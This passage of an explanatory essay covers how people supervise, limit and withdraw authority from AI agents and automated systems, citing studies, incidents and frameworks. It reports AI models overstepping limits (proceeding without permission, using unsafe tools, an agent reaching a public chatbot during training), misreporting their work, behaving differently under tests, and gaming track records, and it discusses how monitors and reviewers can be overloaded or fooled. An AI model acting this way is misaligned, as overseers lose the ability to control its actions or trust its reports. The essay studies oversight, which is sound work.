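To test this, Bansal and colleagues had people play the assembly-line game for 150 rounds and updated Marvin halfway through, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For a second, Marvin now erred on only some of the objects it had previously misjudged, for instance only small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. The third group scored lower than players whose Marvin never improved, while the second group scored higher than those players.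 Scores settled again as players learned the new errors.

The payoffs explain why. A player who knows exactly when an 80% accurate Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If his errors fall to 15% of objects, all within the old pattern, she still earns 3.2 cents with her old habits, and 3.4 once she learns the new pattern. But if the new errors are all on objects where she used to trust him, she earns only 0.2 cents with her old habits, because she accepts wrong answers on 15% of objects and uses "compute" on another 20% that Marvin now gets right.

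Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a particular user if the new model is right wherever the old model was right and the user trusted it. A stricter version, for products with many users, requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates will manage that, so they also define a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right).

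They then trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, giving the first model 200 examples and the second 5,000. The second always ranked cases by risk more accurately, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. The 40% figure, for one of the hospital models, is odd because a second model that gets wrong 60% of the cases the first got right must have fewer right answers overall, unless the first was right at most 62.5% of the time. Better ranking doesn't guarantee more right answers, so that case may be a poor example of a more accurate model. The other pairs still show that ordinary retraining doesn't protect what users have learned.

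Their remedy is to train the new model to minimise *L* + *λD* instead of the usual loss *L*. *D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise new errors. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility reduced performance noticeably more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. That makes sense because a doctor who never trusted the model on elderly patients is little affected if its predictions for them get worse.

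The score is harder to apply to AI agents. A loan is either repaid or not, but two versions of an agent may write different reports or negotiate differently without either being plainly wrong.

### How reliance shifts with experience

The best figures on long-term use come from a developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including those in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

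These users seem to be moving from in the loop, where they approve each action, to on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. They may be interrupting more because they supervise more actively. But the rise may also partly reflect the change of setting, since users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead.

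Anthropic acknowledges that its product asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred all along. The comparison is also skewed by selection. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before reaching that many. The figures also don't show whether users were right to approve what they approved, or whether their trust came from using an earlier model.

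In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second program screens the agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission requests. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but approvals this routine probably reveal little, if anything, about users' trust.

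### Is the machine a teammate?

Military researchers often describe such arrangements as human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and adjust to each other. The National Academies committee, which worked for a wing of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, defends calling an AI system a teammate. It argues that the word does not imply that the system is human, since people and animals make good teams. It also argues that people need not give up control, because a team can have any chain of command. The committee considers human-like design features misleading, and its overall position is that people will have to manage AI carefully for the foreseeable future.

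Critics say that calling a machine a "teammate" invites misplaced trust and blurs responsibility. They have a point about trust. The committee itself says that people readily treat machines as human, even robot vacuum cleaners, and a definition in a report will not stop an operator from understanding "teammate" in its ordinary sense. She may expect the machine to warn her when a task is beyond its ability, or to be good at tasks similar to those it does well, but a learned system may do neither.

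The animal comparison answers part of the complaint about responsibility, because nobody holds a police dog responsible for a bad arrest. But it fails for updates, which are the most awkward feature of learned systems. An overnight update can leave a system that looks the same and performs better on average but fails in different situations, and a dog handler never has to deal with a change like that.

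*Decision-making* (2024), a UK government concept note by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, calls the growing use of human-machine teaming in defence decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". But it also says that current AI systems do not understand as people do, that errors easily erode trust, and that it is unclear who takes responsibility for a model's mistakes. To explain how to share the work, it quotes a comparison of human and machine strengths close to Fitts's list of 1951. Such a comparison is a weak basis for teamwork with a machine that changes every few months.

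There is little evidence about the word itself. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference was not significant on easy tasks, and all-human teams gained more from experience. This suggests that people coordinate differently with a member they think is a machine, even when it is skilled. It doesn't show that they trust it too much, and too little trust may have caused the worse performance.

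"Teammate" is a reasonable word for researchers studying coordination, but it seems a poor one for a training manual, where an operator needs to know which cases to check, or for a contract that sets out who pays for a mistake.

### Working with a machine that changes

Indirect evidence supports training staff on a system's known failures. Players of the assembly-line game learned Marvin's errors from immediate feedback, but each mistaken acceptance cost them 16 cents. Showing staff known failures beforehand should help them avoid some of these mistakes. This training can work only for failures that someone has found and that staff can recognise from what they see.

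Telling users what an update has changed takes less work. A supplier can run the old and new models on the same past cases and list those that only the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues warn that an update may alter too many cases to summarise clearly, and that retraining users each time would be impractical if updates were frequent. Their experiment compared kinds of update rather than kinds of warning, so it doesn't show how much a notice would help.

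The National Academies recommend that people and machines train together, as human teams do. Scores recovered after Marvin's update, which suggests that rehearsing after each change would help, since players could make their serious mistakes in practice. But a rehearsal on ordinary cases may not reveal the new errors. If they affect 1% of cases, there is a 47% chance that none will appear in 75 random ones, so the exercise should include cases on which the two versions differ. An organisation that can't rehearse this way after every update should probably accept fewer updates.

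The most promising practice for agents is to have them state their assumptions before acting. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the job, which a single command may not. Users may also reject plans because of taste, however.

The Romanian technology site Playtech.ro describes two studies of coding agents in *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs, removing one sentence that required the user's consent raised the rate at which Claude Code exceeded its instructions from 0% to 17.1%. This is evidence for making an agent ask, which goes further than having it state its assumptions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gave three coding agents 2,208 vague requests, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs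 broke at least one limit set for the test. Warning the agents about possible consequences did not significantly reduce their tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear.

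## Can people supervise decisions they cannot keep up with?

Knowing where a machine tends to fail helps a supervisor only if they have the skill to step in and the time to check. Automating most of a job can take away both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument for this, mainly about the operators of industrial plants.

### What automation leaves behind

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than normal but is out of practice. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the automated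 system for several years may perform like a novice.

An operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency will also know less about what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Researchers now call a grasp of what is happening and what it implies "situation awareness". Automatic control can reduce it further by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is too late to correct.

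Many of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. Deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse, could also affect a bank. Analysts who spent years investigating payments themselves may be able to tell when the fraud software is wrong, but recruits who have only opened the files it flags may never learn to. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained.

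Her remedy was practice, either on a simulator or by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least to do.

Firms often install a machine because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account, and then even a practised supervisor can't check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". That is too strong where checking is easier than deciding. An analyst who could never score a payment in a millisecond can still phone the customer and ask about it. But when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, the supervisor can do little more than judge whether the machine's decisions look acceptable overall.

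### Attention and trust

Monitoring is hard even for skilled people. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect these events, though somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

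Automation bias is a different problem, because it affects people who have the right evidence in front of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found both inattention and misplaced trust among 36 people given six programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it or question the agent. They fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

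Some participants ran general checks that could not have revealed the mistake. Others saw evidence of it but misread it, which is closer to automation bias. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the rest.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that supervisors need to be good at the work itself, and suggest that people don't learn to supervise agents just by using them.

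Two other tasks contained an obvious failure that the checks did report. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. A visible failure seems to make people more careful only for a short time.

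### Fourteen seconds per case

A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break has 96 seconds for each case if she reviews 300, and about 14 seconds if she reviews 2,000. A bank's analyst can look through a customer's recent payments in 96 seconds, but in 14 she can only read the software's recommendation and agree with it. The same arithmetic applies to an officer who approves targets.

Rushed reviewers can add more errors than they remove. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases a day, the machine alone made 400 errors, and passing its 500 least certain cases to people cut the total to 250. Suppose a cautious manager also sends them the 1,500 middling cases, and the extra work raises their error rate from 10% to 25%. They now make 500 errors in 2,000 cases, and the machine makes 80 in the 8,000 it keeps. The total is 580, more than the 400 the bank would have had with no review.

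The machine would have got 320 of those 2,000 cases wrong, or 16%, so having people review them all helps only if they get fewer than 16% wrong. If one person was handling the whole queue, the manager could hire six more, and reviewers would then have about 100 seconds per case.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument about coding agents. It finds that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe, and that the safest amount of review is below the maximum. These results come from modelling rather than tests on people, so they show that the effect is possible but not at what workload it would begin in a real office. An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately by triggering hundreds of harmless requests before the harmful one.

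The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 960 reviews. At 96 seconds per review, those would be a day's work for more than three people.

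### Knight Capital

Sometimes an automated system does damage before a person can review its decisions. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour because of a fault in its rule-based trading software.

The software took large orders from Knight's trading platform and sent smaller ones to the market to fill them. Feldman's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Certain customer orders then triggered a defect that stopped the software from registering when it had filled an order, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

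The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, announced a settlement with the firm and reported that it had failed to prevent millions of erroneous orders (SEC, 2013). Even two million in an hour would be more than 550 a second, so no employee could have approved each one. While the losses grew, a person could only have noticed that something was wrong, worked out which system was responsible and switched it off.

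Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. In its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls drawn from the order, including ones that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

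One such control would compare the shares the system has bought with the shares customers ordered. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the system had bought 1,100, a separate program would stop it from sending more orders. The program would work whatever had caused the fault, and it would work just as well if the trading system were a learned one. Exchanges apply the same idea when they automatically suspend trading after a very sharp price movement. Such a halt needs no human reaction and gives people time to find out what happened.

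Bainbridge had already reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. If a failure develops within seconds, she wrote, the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. But she distinguished processes that can shut down from those that can't, such as an aircraft in flight. An automatic halt suits a brokerage, which loses some business if it stops trading for ten minutes, but an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew deals with the fault.

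### Watching AI agents

AI agents usually act more slowly than trading software, but they give a supervisor far more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

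In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common reason, in six cases, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising what an agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

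For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's actions. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With only 12 participants, some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, whereas a real product would have to generate them.

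Many agents also ask for permission before they act. As requests pile up, people scrutinise them less, a problem called approval fatigue. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity called it a core weakness of human approval. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a reviewer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Approving a command to run a script, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. People mostly report agents that have caused trouble, so these figures don't show how often review fails.

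There is less evidence about how quickly scrutiny declines. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers only the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. Fatigue could explain the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, but so could an agent that is nearly always right.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve an agent's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it. They add that tired users approve whatever reads well, which worsens the problem of training on approvals. This is plausible, but their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites for lasting harm to AI users' thinking includes self-reports and early studies.

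One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is still running. However, the coding experiment offers some evidence of adaptation. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though they were no better at knowing when they had missed one.

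### Fewer approvals, and other remedies

The best evidence supports asking for fewer approvals and making each one more informative. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive actions, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users. The tests don't show how reliably a user would spot the three remaining problems. The method also can't undo a sent email.

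Reviewing a plan is another way to replace many small approvals with one larger one. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they already supervised agents by planning with them, as well as by setting limits beforehand, watching them work and reviewing the results. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do read them. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study that found involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. Reviewing a plan also can't catch a mistake the agent makes later. In the aquarium task, someone could have approved a good plan and still received an invented price.

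Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. The vigilance experiments support the breaks, and unassisted work should slow deskilling. But nobody appears to have tested such schedules on people who supervise AI agents, and rotation does not help a reviewer who has 14 seconds per case.

They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. A manager could extend this by mixing in cases she knows are right as well as ones she knows are wrong, to check whether reviewers' error rate is above the 16% at which review becomes harmful. With 20 such cases, the measured rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points, so she would need 100 or more. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results for other purposes.

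People can also let the machine act and check a sample of its actions afterwards. If an agent's error rate jumped from 1% to 5%, a random sample of 300 actions from that day would contain about 15 errors instead of three, so a careful reviewer would probably notice the change the next day. That is soon enough only if someone can correct the errors made in the meantime. Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one action in a day's 10,000 is catastrophic, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

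Only another machine can examine every action at an agent's speed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test for programs that point users to important choices an agent did not mention and to the evidence needed to check them. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded an agent's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Bainbridge's worry about broken alarms applies to automated monitors too, especially if the monitor is a model similar to the agent, with similar blind spots.

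A monitor can also recreate the overload it was meant to relieve. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The monitor would produce 90 real alerts and 999 false ones. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have about 26 seconds for each alert, and only one in 12 would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the reviewer would have about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real, and two and a half minutes for each.

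## How is authority granted to a machine, limited and withdrawn?

A principal who can't watch every decision has to exercise much of its control in advance. Suppose a bank wants its fraud software, which already declines single payments, to freeze whole accounts as well. The bank can grant that authority in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide whether to proceed to the next.

| Stage | What the software does | What the bank needs before going further |
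|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Nothing | Agreement on which accounts it may freeze, for how long, and who can switch it off |
| Tests | Judges past and invented cases | A failure rate below a limit set beforehand |
| Shadow trial | Judges live cases, while staff record its choices and ignore them | Choices that still look right once the truth about each account comes out |
| Limited live use | Freezes up to 20 accounts a day, for an hour each | Few wrong freezes, and staff who can lift them in time |
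| Wider use | Freezes accounts up to a higher limit | Continued checks against the same failure rate |

The written statement should include the triggers for withdrawal, because a manager who sets them after trouble has begun will be tempted to put them just above the current error rate.

Armesto and Kolb divide such a statement into four parts: what the job is, which evidence the agent may use, which methods it may use, and on whose authority it acts. Their travel-booking agent must ignore flight lists more than 15 minutes old, and must release a held fare if its request for approval fails. Writing this down exposes gaps. For example, if nobody has entered the meeting time, the agent has to ask for it.

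Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that the limits should come with explicit assumptions that someone keeps up to date. One assumption behind the bank's one-hour freeze is that a customer can reach the fraud desk within the hour. If the desk closes on Sundays, the software should lose its authority that day.

### What a clean test shows

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with that confidence takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. A system that makes a million decisions a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000 will fail about 100 times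 a day.

Even good systems will often fail this test. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Suppliers will therefore want to try again, and the bank should count every attempt, because repeated attempts also help weaker systems pass. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

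Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their trials are. If the 30,000 trials are payments by 300 customers, and the software tends to fail on particular customers, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would raise the upper bound to 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the system will fail as often in use as it did in the test. The Department of Defense's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction on how the department develops software, calls for evaluations in realistic mission environments for this reason. Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests during evaluation. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more trials of the same kind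 won't show how often it fails in use.

### From shadow trial to live use

A shadow trial avoids some of these problems because it uses real cases. A busy bank could collect 30,000 cases in a day, though it might wait weeks to learn which frauds the software had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related exercise, in which the company simulated deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its programming tool, to forecast misaligned behaviour.

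But a shadow trial can't show how the world responds to the software's actions. Fraudsters, for example, will change their methods once the software starts freezing accounts. This limitation is greater for AI agents, because as soon as an agent makes a different choice from the staff, the rest of the recorded case no longer shows what the agent would have faced next.

Limited live use therefore has to follow. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with little track record work under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while those with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. They warn that an agent could build up its record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. A cap can also produce a record of mostly easy cases, even if the agent isn't trying to improve its reputation. If the fraud software may freeze 20 accounts a day and picks the 20 it rates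 as most certain, its record is weak evidence of how it would handle the next 200.

In its recent releases, OpenAI has set stricter conditions for more capable models. *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra requires stronger safeguards because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Infobae reports that, before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, the company assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

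### When the evidence goes out of date

The 30,000 clean trials apply to one version of the software in one setting. An update can change which cases the software gets wrong, as it did for the players whose adviser improved from 80% to 85%. If the supplier updates its model every month, the bank needs about 1,000 verified cases a day to keep its evidence current.

Comparing the two versions on past cases takes less work. If the old version made no mistakes on 30,000 cases, any new mistake must be among the cases where the new version disagrees with it, so staff need to check only those. They could check 50 disagreements in an afternoon. But the comparison covers only the kinds of case the bank has already seen, so it is little use when the software moves to a new country or gets a new tool.

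Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is how long people keep relying on evidence after a change has made it stale. This seems useful. If a bank learns from its supplier's newsletter that its software was updated three weeks ago, it has spent those three weeks relying on tests of a version it no longer runs.

### Limits and the delegation envelope

Limits can apply to actions, amounts, places and times. The bank's software may freeze an account but not close it, and may freeze no more than 20 a day. A cap like this is useful even when the principal doesn't know why an agent fails, as in the flood example. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to complete an engagement within a set area and period. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator.

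The delegation envelope that Armesto and Kolb proposed in April 2026 combines such limits in one condition. An action *a* is inside the envelope when

Pr(the task, evidence, method and authority are all in order) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the action's severity and the required confidence *α* never falls as severity rises. Suppose the threshold is 90% for drafting an email and 99% for holding a fare. An agent that is 98% sure of each of the four conditions, independently, is about 92% sure of all four. It may write the email but must ask before holding the fare. To hold the fare unasked, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

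Armesto and Kolb also show that if every new condition is at least as strict as the one it replaces, the new envelope lies inside the old one. This result doesn't apply to a revision that adds a tool, even if it tightens everything else. A principal can therefore usually tighten conditions at once, but should ask for new evidence before adding a tool.

The weak point is the probability, because an agent that estimates it overconfidently will treat forbidden actions as permitted. Armesto and Kolb suggest checking how much the envelope changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. They also suggest counting needless referrals as well as unauthorised actions, since an agent that refers everything never exceeds its authority. These tests are sensible, but the framework itself has not been tested, even in simulation, and Armesto and Kolb are both executives at a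 company that develops such systems.

### Authority that moves with the evidence

An envelope of this kind changes only when someone revises its terms. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a weight that adjusts as evidence arrives. The organisation acts on

*α* × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − *α*) × (the fallback's recommendation).

Here *α* is a weight between 0 and 1, and the fallback is a method that the organisation has already validated. Suppose the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares and the fallback recommends 40%. If *α* is 0.25, 50% of the fund goes into shares.

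To set the weight *α*, the method assigns a probability to each state the market might be in and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then calculates a risk score, *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*, and tends to lower *α* as the score rises. *H* measures how uncertain the probabilities are, *D* how far they have just moved, and *C* the expected loss under those probabilities. If the method assigns a probability of 1 to a crash being under way, *H* is zero, so the score is zero however large the loss. Dixon's objective includes a separate penalty for operational risk, which may make up for this.

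Dixon simulated four kinds of AI system 500 times each. The table gives the average annual growth of the investment.

| Quality of the AI | Fallback alone | AI alone | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad throughout | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The adaptive weight prevented the losses when the AI failed, but it captured only a third of what a perfect AI would have added. When the AI was bad throughout, using the fallback alone was better than using the adaptive weight. Dixon also compared the method with five simpler rules, using a score that rewards useful AI advice and penalises risky delegation. The adaptive method scored highest in three of the four settings, but it had an advantage because it was the only one designed to optimise this sort of objective. A simple rule that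 shrinks quickly towards the fallback scored highest when the AI was persistently poor.

Outside simulation, Dixon replayed past market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. As the outputs went from degraded to original, the AI's authority, *α*, rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon acknowledges that this test altered the evidence artificially and did not measure forecasting skill, and leaves trials on live systems to future work.

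Blending also works only when the decision is a quantity. A bank can't freeze 40% of an account, although it could let the software decide a varying share of the cases.

### A coding rule and a shelved model

The Department of Defense's instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September 2026, gives AI less authority over more critical code. It encourages AI-assisted programming but requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

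This puts human approval where a mistake would do the most harm, which seems right given how quickly routine approvals lose their value. But someone has to decide which functions are critical, and a change to an ordinary one, such as a shared clock, can disrupt a critical one. Approval also depends on how good the reviewer is, and most of the hidden mistakes in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues went unfixed. The record of models may be the most useful part, because if a model is found to produce a particular flaw, teams can find the code it wrote.

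OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release of an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it was doing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

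The same model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may well be connected, since an agent that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through ones put there on purpose. Jain said the balance is difficult to find.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 when doing so was least disruptive, before any customer depended on it. It set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to Infobae, the safety card for GPT-6.2 states that, when reporting on their work, its models more often leave out obstacles they met. That resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1,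 so OpenAI had evidently not solved the reporting problem. The company says it is investigating the cause.

### Taking authority back

A trigger is easier to act on if it is a number. In the earlier example, staff check a daily sample of 300 actions, which would normally contain about three errors but about 15 if the agent got worse. If they suspend the agent whenever they find nine or more, they have about a 96% chance of catching the increase on the first day and will raise a false alarm about once in nine months.

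Someone also has to act on the trigger. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although the company had meant it to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. At one action a second, an agent could take 9,000 actions in that time. There was also an alert before the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI's on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. It would be safer to stop by default, so that people have to justify a restart instead of a halt.

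Stopping the software is only safe if something else can do its job. Suppose the bank once had 100 analysts, who handled 10,000 cases a day, and now has five. If the software stops, 9,500 cases a day will wait or go through unchecked. If that costs £100,000 a day and the software's fault costs £20,000, the manager will rightly leave the faulty software running. If spare staff and an old rule-based system cut the cost of stopping to £10,000, she can switch it off at once.

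This dependence tends to grow unnoticed. Analysts leave or lose their skills, as Bainbridge feared, and other departments build their own programs on the software's output. A bank that wants to be able to stop using the software therefore has to pay for the fallback while it seems unnecessary, and use it regularly, perhaps by running without the software one day a month. A second model from the same supplier may be a poor fallback. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure.

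Withdrawing only part of a system's authority is often less disruptive than withdrawing all of it. The bank can lower the cap, or let the software recommend freezes without carrying them out. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg.

### Authority passed from agent to agent

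Withdrawal is harder when an agent has passed on some of its authority. An AI agent asked to organise a firm's conference might give the hotel booking to a second agent, which gives the payment to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions needed for the smaller job, so the third could pay one hotel's invoice but not see the firm's other accounts. This limits the damage if an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its legitimate permissions. They also propose restricting which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that can do a job may still be bad at judging which other agents can do it.

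A spending cap has to cover the whole chain of delegation, because small permissions can add up. If an agent with a £10,000 budget lets ten others spend £10,000 each, the firm can lose £100,000 even though every agent stays within the original limit.

Instructions can also drift as they pass from one agent to the next. If each agent has a 95% chance of correctly understanding the one before it, then after five handovers there is a 77% chance that the last agent is doing what the firm wanted. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models generally comply unless a request breaks a safety rule, so small misunderstandings can pass through many agents unquestioned. One of their remedies is to halt the chain at set points until the human principal renews its authority.

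The first agent usually can't watch the third directly, so in the proposed scheme the second agent checks the third's work and sends back a signed report. The first agent judges how well the second checks. A signature proves who sent the report but not that it is accurate, and accurate reporting was one of GPT-6.1 Astra's weaknesses.

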